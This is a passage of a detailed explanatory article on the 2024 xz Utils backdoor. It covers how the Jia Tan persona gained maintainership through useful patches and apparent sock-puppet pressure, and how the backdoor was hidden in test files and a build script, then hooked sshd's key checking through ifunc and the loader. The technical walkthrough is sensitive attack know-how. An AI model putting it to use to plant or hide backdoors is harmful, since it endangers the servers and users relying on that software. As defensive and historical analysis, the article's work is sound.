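# The xz Utils backdoor and the takeover of small, widely used Linux libraries

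## How a small compression library came to run inside Linux servers and AI clusters

XZ Utils is free software for compressing data on Linux and other Unix-like systems. It includes a few command-line tools, chiefly xz, and a library called liblzma, which other programs load to read or write compressed files. Most people who depend on it have never run it by hand. In early 2024, two releases of the package contained a backdoor that would have let the people who planted it take control of certain Linux servers over the internet.

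According to the XZ Utils README, typical files are about 30% smaller than with gzip, the older standard tool. Compression at the highest settings is slow and can use hundreds of megabytes of memory, but unpacking is fairly quick. This suits software distribution, because someone compresses a package once and many computers unpack it.

The XZ Utils history file traces the project to 2005, when a small group was building Tukaani, a variant of the Linux distribution Slackware. A Linux distribution is a complete system assembled from many separately written projects. The group wanted Tukaani to fit on a single 700 MiB disc image, and the LZMA compression method let them fit into that space what took about 1,000 MiB with gzip. Another programmer, Igor Pavlov, had created LZMA and the code they built on. The Tukaani distribution no longer existed by the end of 2007, but one of the group, Lasse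 Collin, kept working on the compression tools. He and Pavlov designed a sturdier file format, .xz, whose first stable specification came out in December 2008, and the tools were renamed after it. The library kept the name liblzma because renaming it would have broken programs that already used it.

From there it spread into core parts of Linux systems. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists some of them: dpkg and rpm, which install software on Debian-type and Red Hat-type systems; the squashfs file system; and the Linux kernel, which can unpack its own compressed image at start-up. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), citing earlier dependency analyses, reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils. Presumably most of those depend on it through some other package. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework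 for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives xz the maximum score, 1.0, for how far Debian's essential and high-priority packages depend on it, but only 0.21 for the project's popularity.

Collin looked after all this more or less alone. As maintainer, he had the authority to accept changes and publish releases. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes him as the solo maintainer since 2009, with around ten active people on the project's chat channel. The work was unpaid and was not his full-time job, the programmer Russ Cox notes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025). For most of that time this worked because the software was stable and needed little attention. In June 2022, when strangers on the mailing list were pressing him to hand the project over, Collin reminded them in an email that it was "an unpaid hobby project"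 (quoted in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, compiled by Cox, 2024).

### From the repository to a running machine

Suppose that Collin corrects a fault in liblzma's decompression code. The correction passes through several hands before it runs on anybody's server.

Code for xz first enters the upstream repository. "Upstream" means the original project from which others take their code, and the repository is its public record of the source files and every change to them. Anyone can read it, but only people with commit access can alter it. For most of xz's life that meant Collin, so the author of a change was often also the person who approved it. Lins and colleagues point out that GitHub, the hosting service, can require a second person's approval before a change goes in, but a project with one active maintainer has no second person to ask. Google's OSS-Fuzz service also runs continuous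 automatic tests on important open-source projects, including xz, to find accidental programming errors such as buffer overflows.

When enough changes have accumulated, the maintainer publishes a release tarball, an archive of the source files for that version. GitHub generates such archives automatically from the repository. An xz release also included four more that the maintainer uploaded by hand, along with signature files. Projects like xz usually add ready-made build scripts to the hand-made archives so that people compiling the code need fewer tools, and Przymus and Durieux call this difference normal. The attackers later took advantage of it to include one extra file. The signature lets a recipient confirm whose key signed the archive and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the contents match the repository or that the signer is honest.

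Linux distributions then package the upstream release. In Debian, one of the oldest distributions and the basis of Ubuntu, each package has its own maintainer, who is often a volunteer and usually not the upstream maintainer. According to Debian's *Managing Packages*, the package maintainer takes the original upstream tarball and adds a separate file with Debian's changes. Before uploading, the maintainer should run lintian, a program that looks for packaging mistakes, and try installing, upgrading and removing the package. Comparing it with the previous version is optional. The maintainer then signs the upload with a key that Debian recognises. An archive administrator checks packages that are new to Debian. The archive software accepts updates to existing packages into "unstable", Debian's development version, with no further human check, and Debian's build machines compile them.

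Hertzog (2011) advised Debian developers who upload packages on other people's behalf to open every file in the directory of Debian's additions and to verify that the tarball was the one the upstream author had distributed. These checks are sensible, but they mainly cover Debian's own work and whether the tarball is a true copy, so a tarball that the upstream maintainer had tampered with would pass.

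Debian's archive checks constrained the attacker a little. Debian keeps a cryptographic hash (in effect, a fingerprint) of the source archives it has accepted, so nobody could change the contents of an existing xz version unnoticed. As Cox observes, the attacker had to publish a new version.

After that, Debian relies largely on time. Scripts that run twice a day move a package from unstable to "testing" once it has waited a set number of days, provided that it has brought no new serious bugs, has compiled on every type of processor it compiled on before, and breaks nothing else. Testing eventually becomes the next "stable" release, the one that most servers run. Stable has much stricter rules, and its release managers want to see the exact changes in any proposed update and want them to be minimal. But a whole new upstream version normally enters through unstable, where the scrutiny is lightest.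 Version 5.6.0 of xz, the first with the backdoor, was in unstable two days after its release and in testing eight days later.

*A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with seven maintainers from five distributions: Alpine, Arch, Debian, Ubuntu and Wolfi. When asked what they already did against malicious code, most named signing and reproducible builds. A build is reproducible when compiling the same source in the same way always produces identical binary files, so an outsider can repeat it and confirm that nobody interfered with the compilation. This does not help if the source itself is malicious. Before the xz attack, these distributions had rarely considered scanning packages for malware, except for Wolfi, a young distribution from Chainguard, a company that employed some of the researchers. Several maintainers considered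 slow, staged releases a defence because they give people time to notice problems. Seven interviews are a small sample, but the practices the maintainers described closely match Debian's written procedure.

Many servers now run their programs in containers. A container packages a program with the system files it needs and isolates it from other programs, while sharing the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. Docker's *Base images* explains that a build usually begins with a base image, a ready-made set of operating system files to which the builder adds the application. The standard Debian image is deliberately small, with only the packages that Debian classes as "required", but it includes liblzma because dpkg uses it. According to Docker (2025), the image's builders work from a dated snapshot of Debian's archive and publish the exact package versions and a checksum so that others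 can regenerate the same files. This is good evidence that the image faithfully copies packages from the archive on that date, but it also means that the image contains any flaws those packages had.

In the last step, an administrator, or more often an automatic updater, downloads the package or image to the machine that will run it. The package manager checks the archive's signature and the hashes of the files, then installs them. If an administrator looks at the update, they will probably see only a package name and a version number.

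### Why a login server loaded a compression library

Liblzma is a shared library, a file of compiled functions that any number of programs can use without each containing a copy. A program file lists the libraries it requires, and when the program starts, a part of the system called the dynamic loader finds them and loads them into the program's memory. Sharing one file saves space, and correcting that file fixes every program that uses it. Libraries can require other libraries, which the loader also loads. A program can therefore end up with a library in its memory that its developers never chose and may not know about, because a library they did choose needs it. Programmers call such a library a transitive dependency.

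The backdoor targeted sshd, the server half of OpenSSH. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote Linux machines, and sshd waits for connections from the network. OpenSSH's developers use few dependencies, and the version of sshd they publish does not use liblzma. Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, explained the connection in his public warning, Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Debian and several other distributions had patched sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, when it had finished starting. The preferred way to do this was a function called sd_notify in the libsystemd library, so the distributions made sshd load libsystemd.

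Sending that notice does not require compression. But libsystemd also has functions for other jobs, such as reading systemd's log files, which can be compressed, and at the time it required several compression libraries, including liblzma. Each time sshd started, the loader therefore loaded libsystemd and liblzma along with it, so that sshd could send a short status message.

Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions that use systemd had this patch. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS did not. Gentoo had already adopted version 5.6.0 of xz, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records crashes among Gentoo users on the day of release, but sshd there never loaded the library, so the backdoor could not reach it. Cox calls Debian's looser attitude to sshd's dependencies a key enabler of the attack. That seems right, though nobody had to be careless for it to happen, because the patch solved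 a real problem and linked sshd to liblzma only indirectly, where the patch's developers weren't looking. Systemd's own developers had begun to see the risk, and on 5 March 2024 they merged a change that removed the link, but it came too late for the versions that distributions were then using.

The sshd program was a valuable target because it handles visitors before it knows who they are and has the rights of root, the administrator account that can read and change anything on the machine. It needs these rights to open a session as whichever user has logged in. Linux grants them to the whole running program, including the code of any library it has loaded. Once loaded, liblzma could therefore do whatever sshd could, such as alter the functions that sshd uses to check a visitor's key.

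The computers that train and serve AI models are mostly Linux servers with specialised chips, and they get these libraries by the same route. Their operators install an ordinary distribution on each host and usually run the AI software in containers, which start from base images of the same few distributions. They then add drivers and machine-learning frameworks. Liblzma is installed with the package manager and often again with Python, the main language of machine learning, whose standard library includes a module for .xz files. For an attack like this one, the host matters more than the container, because a container seldom runs sshd, and Freund found that the malicious code became active only in a program that had started as sshd. An attacker with root on the host can read whatever the jobs on that machine can read, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

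### The outcome

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches to XZ Utils. By the end of 2022 this person could change the repository directly. In February and March 2024 they published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained the backdoor. On an affected machine, anyone holding one particular private key could send commands to sshd and have them run as root, without logging in. On 28 March Freund, who worked on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, traced oddly slow logins on his Debian system to liblzma, and he published his findings the next day. By then the two versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Debian's unstable and testing branches and the Fedora 40 beta, and Debian had already gone back to older code.

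*xz backdoor*, which Collin wrote as Larhzu (2024), reported that Jia Tan had made and signed both tarballs, and that the code needed to trigger the backdoor had never been in the repository. Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024. The XZ Utils list of authors now includes Jia Tan under the heading "Special author" and attributes the backdoor to him and "the team behind him". Collin is still the lead maintainer. The XZ Utils (2026) release notes list version 5.8.3, dated 31 March 2026, which fixes an ordinary memory bug.

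## 2021 to 2023: how the Jia Tan persona became a maintainer of xz

Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, dates Jia Tan's GitHub account, JiaT75, to 26 January 2021. Nine months later, on 29 October, Jia Tan sent a first patch to the xz mailing list. It added a small file that sets how text editors indent the code. A second patch, sent a month later, addressed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Both were harmless. Securelist counts more than 500 patches from the account to several projects since early 2022, so anyone who looked Jia Tan up would have found what seemed to be a busy volunteer.

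In 2021 Jia Tan made a change to libarchive, a library for reading and writing archives, that later drew suspicion. The library's tar program had removed control characters from file names before printing them in error messages, and the new code did not. In principle, someone could then give a file a name that sent commands to the user's terminal. Maste, a FreeBSD developer, restored the safer function on 29 March 2024, the day of Freund's public warning (*tar*, 2024). According to Gentoo's bug tracker, libarchive's developers then began a general review of their code. One writer on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) called the change minor and "not usable for large-scale attacks", since most command-line tools never filter file names. The writer guessed that Jia Tan was testing whether a project would accept weaker security. That is possible, but a newcomer with no bad intentions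 could easily have made the same edit.

### The complaints of April to June 2022

On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first commit (a recorded change to the code) authored under Jia Tan's email address. It added some missing safety checks to liblzma. By late April he had merged four of Jia Tan's patches, and a larger one that let programs describe compression settings as text was waiting on the mailing list.

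Then someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain about the wait. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* puts the first complaint on 22 April, but the message headers that Securelist reproduces show 27 and 28 April. Kumar sent six such messages in two threads over eight weeks. The first was almost friendly, unlike the later ones. In it, Kumar praised Jia Tan's work and regretted that users would wait years for it.

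On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a separate version of the software that Collin was also responsible for. Its code had not changed in over a year. Collin apologised the same day and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future. He added that something would have to change because he had so little time.

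Kumar joined that thread on 7 June to say that nothing would happen until there was a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, "mostly due to longterm mental health issues". In the same email, he again mentioned that Jia Tan might take on more and reminded the list that the project was an unpaid hobby. On 14 June Kumar accused him of choking the repository and asked why he was waiting to hand over the project. A week later Ens expressed sympathy about his health, told him that "the community desires more", and proposed that he give up one of the two projects. On 22 June Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why they couldn't commit the patch themselves.

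Collin's reply on 29 June described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already" and said that a change of maintainership was under way. In another part of the message, which the forum user Thorned_Rose later quoted, Collin wrote that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer or handing the projects over. He said this was "not a trivial thing to do", because the person would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in this software.

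Most people who have studied the emails think that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets invented to support Jia Tan. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who found that many of the addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Securelist notes that all three made similar spelling mistakes and used the same style of address, a name followed by digits at a free provider. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that the accounts fitted a familiar pattern of coordinated fakes, but that coincidence was possible. The Intercept adds that professional guidance on running fake identities recommends an elaborate online history, which these accounts lacked. Ens also reappeared on the list in March 2024 with polite questions about the speed of the Java version, which is odd for a throwaway account. Even so, it is hard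 to explain, except as a campaign, why two strangers with no history both wanted the same unusual thing within weeks of each other.

### How Jia Tan's control widened

From the summer of 2022, Jia Tan answered questions on the mailing list with increasing authority. By December, FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system, had imported a copy of xz whose authors file listed Collin and Jia Tan as joint maintainers. The dates below come from Cox's timeline.

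| Date | Change | What it gave Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | Jia Tan posts the plan for version 5.4.0 | A public role in planning releases |
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joins the project's GitHub organisation | No special access yet, but a necessary step towards it |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin replaces his own address for bug reports with one that forwards to both of them | A copy of each report |
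| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges a batch of changes directly | Proof of commit access by this date |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan tags version 5.4.2 | A part in making releases |
| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan edits the project's OSS-Fuzz settings | Bug reports from Google's automatic tests |
| 22 June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" submits the ifunc patches | A mechanism that the backdoor later needed |
| 7 July 2023 | Jia Tan switches ifunc off in the OSS-Fuzz builds | Less automatic testing of that code |
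| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the XZ Utils web page to GitHub | Control of the page |

Accounts of Jia Tan's first release differ. Cox gives version 5.4.2, in March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux give 13 December 2022. Collin's review notes on the Tukaani website are the better source because he handled the files. According to them, Jia Tan signed the tag for 5.4.2, which marks the code in the repository that belongs to that version, but Collin built and signed the tarball. The first tarball in the 5.4 series that Jia Tan made alone was 5.4.3. Who made each tarball matters because the attackers later hid their trigger in one. Collin has since checked Jia Tan's tarballs for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious.

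Accounts of the move to GitHub also differ. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created the organisation and the repository there on 12 December 2022, which would have made Jia Tan their first owner. Cox writes that Jia Tan joined the organisation six weeks earlier, which would mean it already existed. Collin, writing as Larhzu, reports that nobody else, Jia Tan included, ever had access to the main tukaani.org site or the repositories he kept there.

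The patches from Hans Jansen are harder to judge. They made liblzma use ifunc, a Linux feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function as a program starts, to pick the fastest checksum routine for the processor. Collin reworked the code and Jia Tan merged it. The speed gain was small but real, and Przymus and Durieux say it is still uncertain whether the patches were a genuine improvement or part of the plan. Jansen's later behaviour suggests they were part of the plan. The account contributed nothing else to xz, then reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to take the backdoored version, and messages from more unknown addresses supported the request.

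Jia Tan turned ifunc off in the OSS-Fuzz builds, saying it conflicted with a tool for catching memory errors. Cox thinks the change may have been innocent by itself. A new co-maintainer could also reasonably want to receive the OSS-Fuzz reports. Moving the web page looks a little more suspicious. Przymus and Durieux checked the accounts active on GitHub in this period and found that nearly all had believable histories. The exception they mention is the user who opened the request that led to the move.

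Some changes that commentators found suspicious have ordinary explanations. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, lists Jia Tan's rewrite of the project's security policy as an attempt to contain the disclosure of flaws. Collin writes in his notes that he had already asked for simpler forms on GitHub and that a shorter policy also seemed reasonable to him. He preferred to keep reported flaws private for 21 to 30 days, while Jia Tan wanted to keep the period at 90. Two large changes to the decompression code in February 2024 also alarmed later readers, but Jia Tan had written the original versions in April 2023 at Collin's request, and Collin still considers them good.

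### What the commit history shows

Przymus and Durieux wanted to check the project's whole record because earlier accounts were mostly based on selected examples. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and looked up 62 email addresses in a database of data breaches. They labelled the emails, reviews and discussions by hand and used a program to classify 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translations.

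One account divides the story into five phases. In the first, Jia Tan proposes patches and reviews other people's code. The second begins in February 2022, when Collin accepts a commit, the third with the move to GitHub in December 2022, and the fourth with the introduction of ifunc in June 2023. The last begins on 22 January 2024, with the first commit that prepared for the backdoor. Only eight commits were malicious, all of them from 2024. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, an example from the documentation of a program that analyses commit records, counts 449 commits by Jia Tan, so fewer than 2% were malicious.

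Most of the lines that Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations. Przymus and Durieux see this as an easy way to look active without attracting much scrutiny, and they expect language models to make it even easier. They suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied text from other projects, because one person is unlikely to know so many languages. But line counts probably overstate how much of the work this was, since translation files are long and a small correction to the compression code may have taken much more thought. Collin later checked the translations and found them in order. They differed from the translators' own files mostly in spacing, and he or Jia Tan had usually discussed those changes with the translators.

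The mailing list became more active in the second phase. Eight participants joined the 29 who had been active before, and six of the eight wrote only during that period. Some of them may have been real people rather than sock puppets, since Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts, and a project that is becoming active again also attracts real people. The researchers had no access to private messages or the full chat history. This gap is serious because Collin wrote in 2022 that much of Jia Tan's help had come off the list, and most of the trust probably developed there.

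### Could a program have spotted the pattern?

Defected is a program that flags contributors whose time zone keeps changing, based on the local time recorded in each commit by the computer that made it. Run on 2,676 xz commits, it flagged Jia Tan with 14 changes, Collin with 36, and Jonathan Nieder, an occasional contributor, with four. Its developers treat Collin and Nieder as false alarms, but they consider Jia Tan correctly flagged because two of the changes implied impossibly fast travel. On 27 June 2023, for instance, Jia Tan seemed to get from Eastern Europe to East Asia in a little over an hour.

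But this was probably a false alarm as well. Nine of 450 commits carried the unusual times. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, the programmer Joey Hess (2024) pointed out that Jia Tan had written many of the odd commits but Collin had applied them to the repository, so the times could have come from Collin's computer. Alejandro Colomar, another developer in that discussion, had suspected visits to an intelligence agency. When he looked again, he found that Jia Tan had recently reapplied some of Collin's commits in a way that copied their original times. In a correction quoted in Bachmeyer (2024), he called the clue "a red herring" and concluded that Jia Tan had consistently worked in one time zone. Collin's notes give similar explanations. Defected flagged the right person, but apparently for the same ordinary reasons that it flagged the others.

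Jia Tan's working hours are not much better as evidence. Another contributor to the Openwall (2024) list shared a script that found about 85% of Jia Tan's commits were made in the five hours from noon UTC, or about 91% excluding 2024. In Jia Tan's stated time zone, those hours are 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., when a volunteer with a day job might well be programming. The script's author thought the pattern might help find related accounts but expected false positives.

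Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*. They would keep a running map of who changes which files, how contributors talk to one another and how much influence each has, then send the most suspicious parts of the code for closer inspection. To illustrate the idea, they analysed xz's commits, GitHub issues and mailing list from 2008 to 2025. They found that from January 2022 to June 2024, Jia Tan changed 132 lines per file on average, compared with 47 for Collin. The largest changes, and some of the peaks in Jia Tan's influence over the repository, came around the time of the backdoor. The malicious commits came at unusual hours, but so did some harmless ones in January 2023.

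The difference in size may have little to do with malice, because someone who handles a lot of documentation and translations will change many lines at once. Welsh and colleagues also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub posts by features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone. The posts separated best into two groups, one mainly from early 2023 and the other from mid-2023, which they take as a sign that two people may have shared the account. This evidence is thin, because the sorting method, k-means, divides any set of texts into as many groups as the user requests, and one person's style can change with the subject or with confidence. Welsh and colleagues also connect the second group's more negative tone with the pressure on Collin, though the known emails demanding a new maintainer had stopped a year earlier.

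Welsh and colleagues call their work a position paper and say that the field still needs a test bed. They looked for ways in which a known culprit stood out, but they do not report how many honest maintainers would stand out in the same ways. Without that number, nobody can say whether the method would be useful. A distribution with thousands of upstream projects could investigate many people who had simply become enthusiastic, changed jobs or started working at night.

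### Why it worked

Jia Tan did useful work that Collin needed. Besides the patches, Jia Tan wrote tests, answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code, some of it fairly complicated. Someone who only wanted to look useful would have done less. Collin could also judge Jia Tan on the quality of the work, which is how open-source projects normally choose maintainers, and the work was mostly good.

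The complaints made the need seem more urgent and gave Collin the impression that his users wanted a change, though the people demanding it may all have been working with Jia Tan. Cox thinks the fake accounts were there to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and writes that "it worked". But Collin had already mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest emails, and had long been thinking about a co-maintainer, so the campaign may only have hurried a decision he would have made anyway.

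A company would usually involve a manager, a second engineer or a personnel department before giving someone this much authority. xz's maintainer, who had health problems and little time, made the decision alone. Jia Tan was the only available candidate, and whoever was behind the persona had planned to be available.

No one checked who Jia Tan was. Collin knew only an email address, a chat name and Jia Tan's past contributions. There were small inconsistencies, such as a commit under a different email address in June 2022 and another under the fuller name "Jia Cheong Tan" that December, but a mistake in someone's Git settings would explain both. Checking identities would make such an operation harder and might deter a lone attacker. It would be less effective against an intelligence service that can supply identity documents and even a person willing to present them. It would also exclude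 honest contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Corbet doubts that Collin's exhaustion explains everything, because well-paid maintainers with plenty of time also welcome help from strangers. He argues that a patient attacker has a good chance of gaining trust in many important projects. I think he is right about the chance of success, but a maintainer's exhaustion still affects how much effort the attacker needs.

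Infiltrating a project with several active maintainers would have taken longer or required more personas. One reader replied to Corbet's article that requiring several reviewers would help only slightly, because a determined group could impersonate several maintainers.

### Would an attentive maintainer have noticed?

Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one after the attack, and his notes show that he had also been attentive at the time. In January 2023 he fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests and reversed another change within days because he disliked it. That May, his objection in the chat came slightly too late to keep an error out of the main code, and a second commit removed it. He gave in twice after Jia Tan kept insisting, once about how the tests used liblzma's internal files and once about additions to liblzma's programming interface that he still finds useless. These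 were ordinary disagreements between programmers, and neither concession did any harm.

Collin also looked at the releases. One of the archives for version 5.4.4 was clearly too big, so he had Jia Tan compress it again. With 5.4.5, he noticed that the tarball recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The most likely cause was that Jia Tan had run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own, but Jia Tan would not admit this, even though admitting it would have been the easiest way to end the questions. Collin then built the tarball himself, compared it with Jia Tan's, found no other problem and let the release go ahead.

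Lasse Collin caught bugs, untidy code and a badly packed archive, and once noticed Jia Tan being evasive. He did not catch an attack in those years because, as far as anyone has found, the repository contained no malicious code until January 2024. The closest thing to it was the ifunc patches, which did what their descriptions said. Reading the code more carefully would not have revealed what Jia Tan meant to do later.

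The claim is stronger for the last few weeks. If Collin had compared the tarball for version 5.6.0 with one of his own, as he had for 5.4.5, he would probably have seen that one build script was different. But other generated files can also differ when two people use different versions of the same tools, so he would still have had to recognise that this script was malicious. He would also have had to keep checking every release from a colleague who had by then worked with him for more than two years.

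## February and March 2024: what the backdoor did and how it was hidden

The build script that differed, build-to-host.m4, started a chain of further scripts that added about 88 kilobytes of malicious machine code to liblzma while a distribution was compiling its package. The script could do almost nothing by itself, but Jia Tan had already put everything else the chain needed into the public repository, disguised as test data.

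Developers of a compression library keep sample files to test how it handles damaged and unusual input. The folder of samples in xz was much older than Jia Tan's involvement. According to its README, people had made many of the samples by hand in a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes, and no source code for them existed. Russ Cox quotes this in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), his line-by-line account of the build stage, and calls such files a fact of life for this kind of library. The folder was one of the few places in the repository where nobody expected to be able to read the contents. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added some new samples, two of which contained the backdoor: bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, supposedly a damaged archive, and good-large_compressed.lzma, supposedly an intact one.

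Freund thought that no test in version 5.6.0 used these files. But Collin explains in his notes on the Tukaani website that xz's test script selects files in the folder by name pattern, so it would have tried to decompress these too.

The first malicious commit was probably on 22 January, but the backdoor itself arrived on 23 February. Accounts of when the malicious commits began differ mainly because they count different things. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* starts the attack on 23 February, while Przymus and Durieux start its last phase on 22 January. Collin's notes give only the month, but they support the earlier date. He identifies a January commit as the first to prepare for the backdoor, and writes that his remark about another January commit "gave a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". The January work probably concerned the RISC-V test files, because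 Collin was adding support for RISC-V processors at the time and lists an update to those files among the malicious commits of March. It is unclear what they contributed, because analysts have extracted the whole backdoor from the two February files.

### From the tarball to the compiled library

Before anyone compiles xz, a script named configure examines the machine and writes instructions for the compiler. A standard tool, GNU Autoconf, generates configure using small supporting files whose names end in .m4. Projects often include these files only in the tarball. The GNU project publishes a harmless build-to-host.m4, and the attackers altered a copy of it. They raised its serial number, updated the copyright year and added lines about as hard to read as the rest. Cox thinks the changes would have looked fairly plausible to anyone who checked.

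On 15 February, Jia Tan had also added the file's name to .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. Collin considers even this change correct in itself, because the standard tools create the file along with several similar ones.

Lins and colleagues report that the archives Jia Tan uploaded to GitHub by hand also contained the altered file. Only the automatically generated ones lacked it. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* is therefore not quite right when it describes the GitHub releases as harmless and suggests that only downloads from the project's own web address contained the file.

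One of the added lines searched all the source files for four hash signs followed by five letters or digits and four more hash signs, a pattern that only bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz contained. Another line took the last part of that file's name, "xz", and used it as the name of the program that would decompress the file, so the build script never named the file or the decompression command. The archive was corrupt only because the attackers had swapped tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores. The build script reversed the swaps, decompressed the archive and ran the resulting short shell script, a list of commands for the system's command interpreter.

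This short script then opened good-large_compressed.lzma, a file that decompresses without errors but contains much filler. The script discarded 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, repeated this sixteen times in all, and then kept one last fragment. About 33 kilobytes remained. The script undid a simple substitution cipher on the end of this data and decompressed the result, which was a second, much longer script. The rest was an object file containing the malicious machine code. The attackers had encrypted it with a variant of RC4, an old cipher, which they had programmed in awk, a text-processing language. Gynvael Coldwind had untangled the scripts by 30 March, the day after Freund's warning, in an analysis that Solar Designer (2024) passed on to the Openwall security mailing list.

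The longer script ran twice. During configuration, it inserted lines at scattered places in the Makefile, the file of instructions for compiling liblzma. Those lines started the script again during compilation, when it decrypted the object file and made an edited copy of crc64_fast.c, one of xz's real source files. It compiled the two together and put the result where the compiler's normal output for crc64_fast.c would have been. It also had the compiler record the usual file name in the debugging information, then deleted its temporary files. If a step failed, the script restored the original output and the build continued as normal, so the package maintainer would have seen no error message.

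### Who received the backdoor

Someone who compiled the 5.6.0 tarball themselves would normally have got a clean library, because the script added the backdoor only under certain conditions. The machine had to run Linux on an x86-64 processor, the type in most servers. The build had to use GCC, the GNU compiler, and the GNU linker, which joins compiled pieces into a finished file, and it had to produce a shared library with ifunc switched on. The script also looked for signs that it was running as part of the build of a Debian package or an RPM, the Red Hat equivalent.

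Freund suspected this last condition was meant to make the backdoor harder for investigators to reproduce. It would also have kept the code off unusual systems where it might have crashed and attracted attention. He thought the backdoor could probably work only with glibc, the standard C library of most distributions, which would rule out distributions such as Alpine that use another.

The script also checked that several xz source files looked as expected. One check looked for a file named crc_x86_clmul.h, which had received that name only on 11 January 2024, when Collin tidied up the code. Cox infers that the attackers had started work well before then and had to adapt their script to the new name. According to Collin's notes, Jia Tan at first disliked the rearrangement of this code and accepted it only in January, which fits Cox's inference. Programmers often disagree about such changes,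 but a half-finished backdoor would have given Jia Tan an additional reason to want the files left alone.

### What happened when sshd started

The memory addresses of a program's library functions are not fixed in advance, so the program looks them up in the global offset table, which the dynamic loader fills in. Many distributions build important programs so that the loader fills in the whole table at startup and then makes it read-only. Otherwise, an attacker who found a memory error in the program could change an address in the table to redirect a call to their own code.

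The attackers had to change the table before the loader locked it, and the ifunc feature let them do so. A library that uses ifunc supplies a small function called a resolver, which the loader runs to determine which version of the real function to use. Liblzma had resolvers for two checksum functions, and each checked whether the processor supported certain fast instructions. The original source code did this by calling __get_cpuid, with two underscores at the front. The edited copy called _get_cpuid, with one underscore, which the malicious object file supplied. This function returned the right answer about the processor and also started the backdoor.

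The security measure helped the attackers, because when the loader fills in the whole table at the start, it also runs the resolvers then, while the table can still be changed. Their script ensured this by adding the necessary option to liblzma's build if it was missing. Linux also prevents programs from altering their own machine code as they run, but the backdoor didn't need to alter sshd's code because one false address in the table was enough.

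smx-smx, in *XZ Backdoor Analysis and symbol mapping*, a set of notes that several programmers helped to correct, traces the first steps. The loader ran the resolver for lzma_crc32 first, and the backdoor only counted the call. At the second call, for lzma_crc64, it began its real work. It found its way to the table of addresses, briefly replaced one entry with the address of its own main function, called that function as if it were asking about the processor, and put the original entry back.

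The loader processes liblzma before sshd, so when the backdoor started, the loader had not yet filled in the entry that the attackers wanted to change. They solved this with the loader's auditing feature, which lets developers have the loader call their own function each time it matches a name to an address. Developers ordinarily supply a separate library for this, but the backdoor edited the loader's internal records in memory instead. Securelist found that it included a small disassembler, a program that interprets machine code, and used it to read the loader's instructions and locate those records.

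Once this audit hook was in place, the loader called it for one name after another. The hook did nothing until the loader reached RSA_public_decrypt, a function that sshd uses to check users' keys. The backdoor then put its own address into sshd's table and removed the hook. The loader soon made the table read-only, with the false address in it.

Freund described most of this sequence in his first public warning, although he wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He had recorded which branches the processor took with the backdoor active and with it inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged.

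### A command inside a login attempt

In RSA, a widely used system of public-key cryptography, the holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Despite its name, the function RSA_public_decrypt checks these signatures. The backdoor had to receive messages through this function from people who had not logged in.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explained how this was possible in posts that Patrakov (2024) copied to the Openwall list. Anyone connecting to the server can present an OpenSSH certificate, which is a public key with somebody's signature on it. The certificate also includes the signer's public key, which sshd uses to check the signature as soon as it reads the certificate. A stranger can therefore make up a public key and have sshd pass it to RSA_public_decrypt. The attackers put their commands in the modulus,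 the very large number that makes up most of an RSA public key.

A programmer using the name amlweems worked out the format and published it with *xzbot*, a tool for demonstrating the backdoor. The message takes up 256 bytes, the size of the modulus in an ordinary 2,048-bit key. The first 16 bytes contain three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, from which the backdoor calculates the type of command:

type = *a* × *b* + *c*

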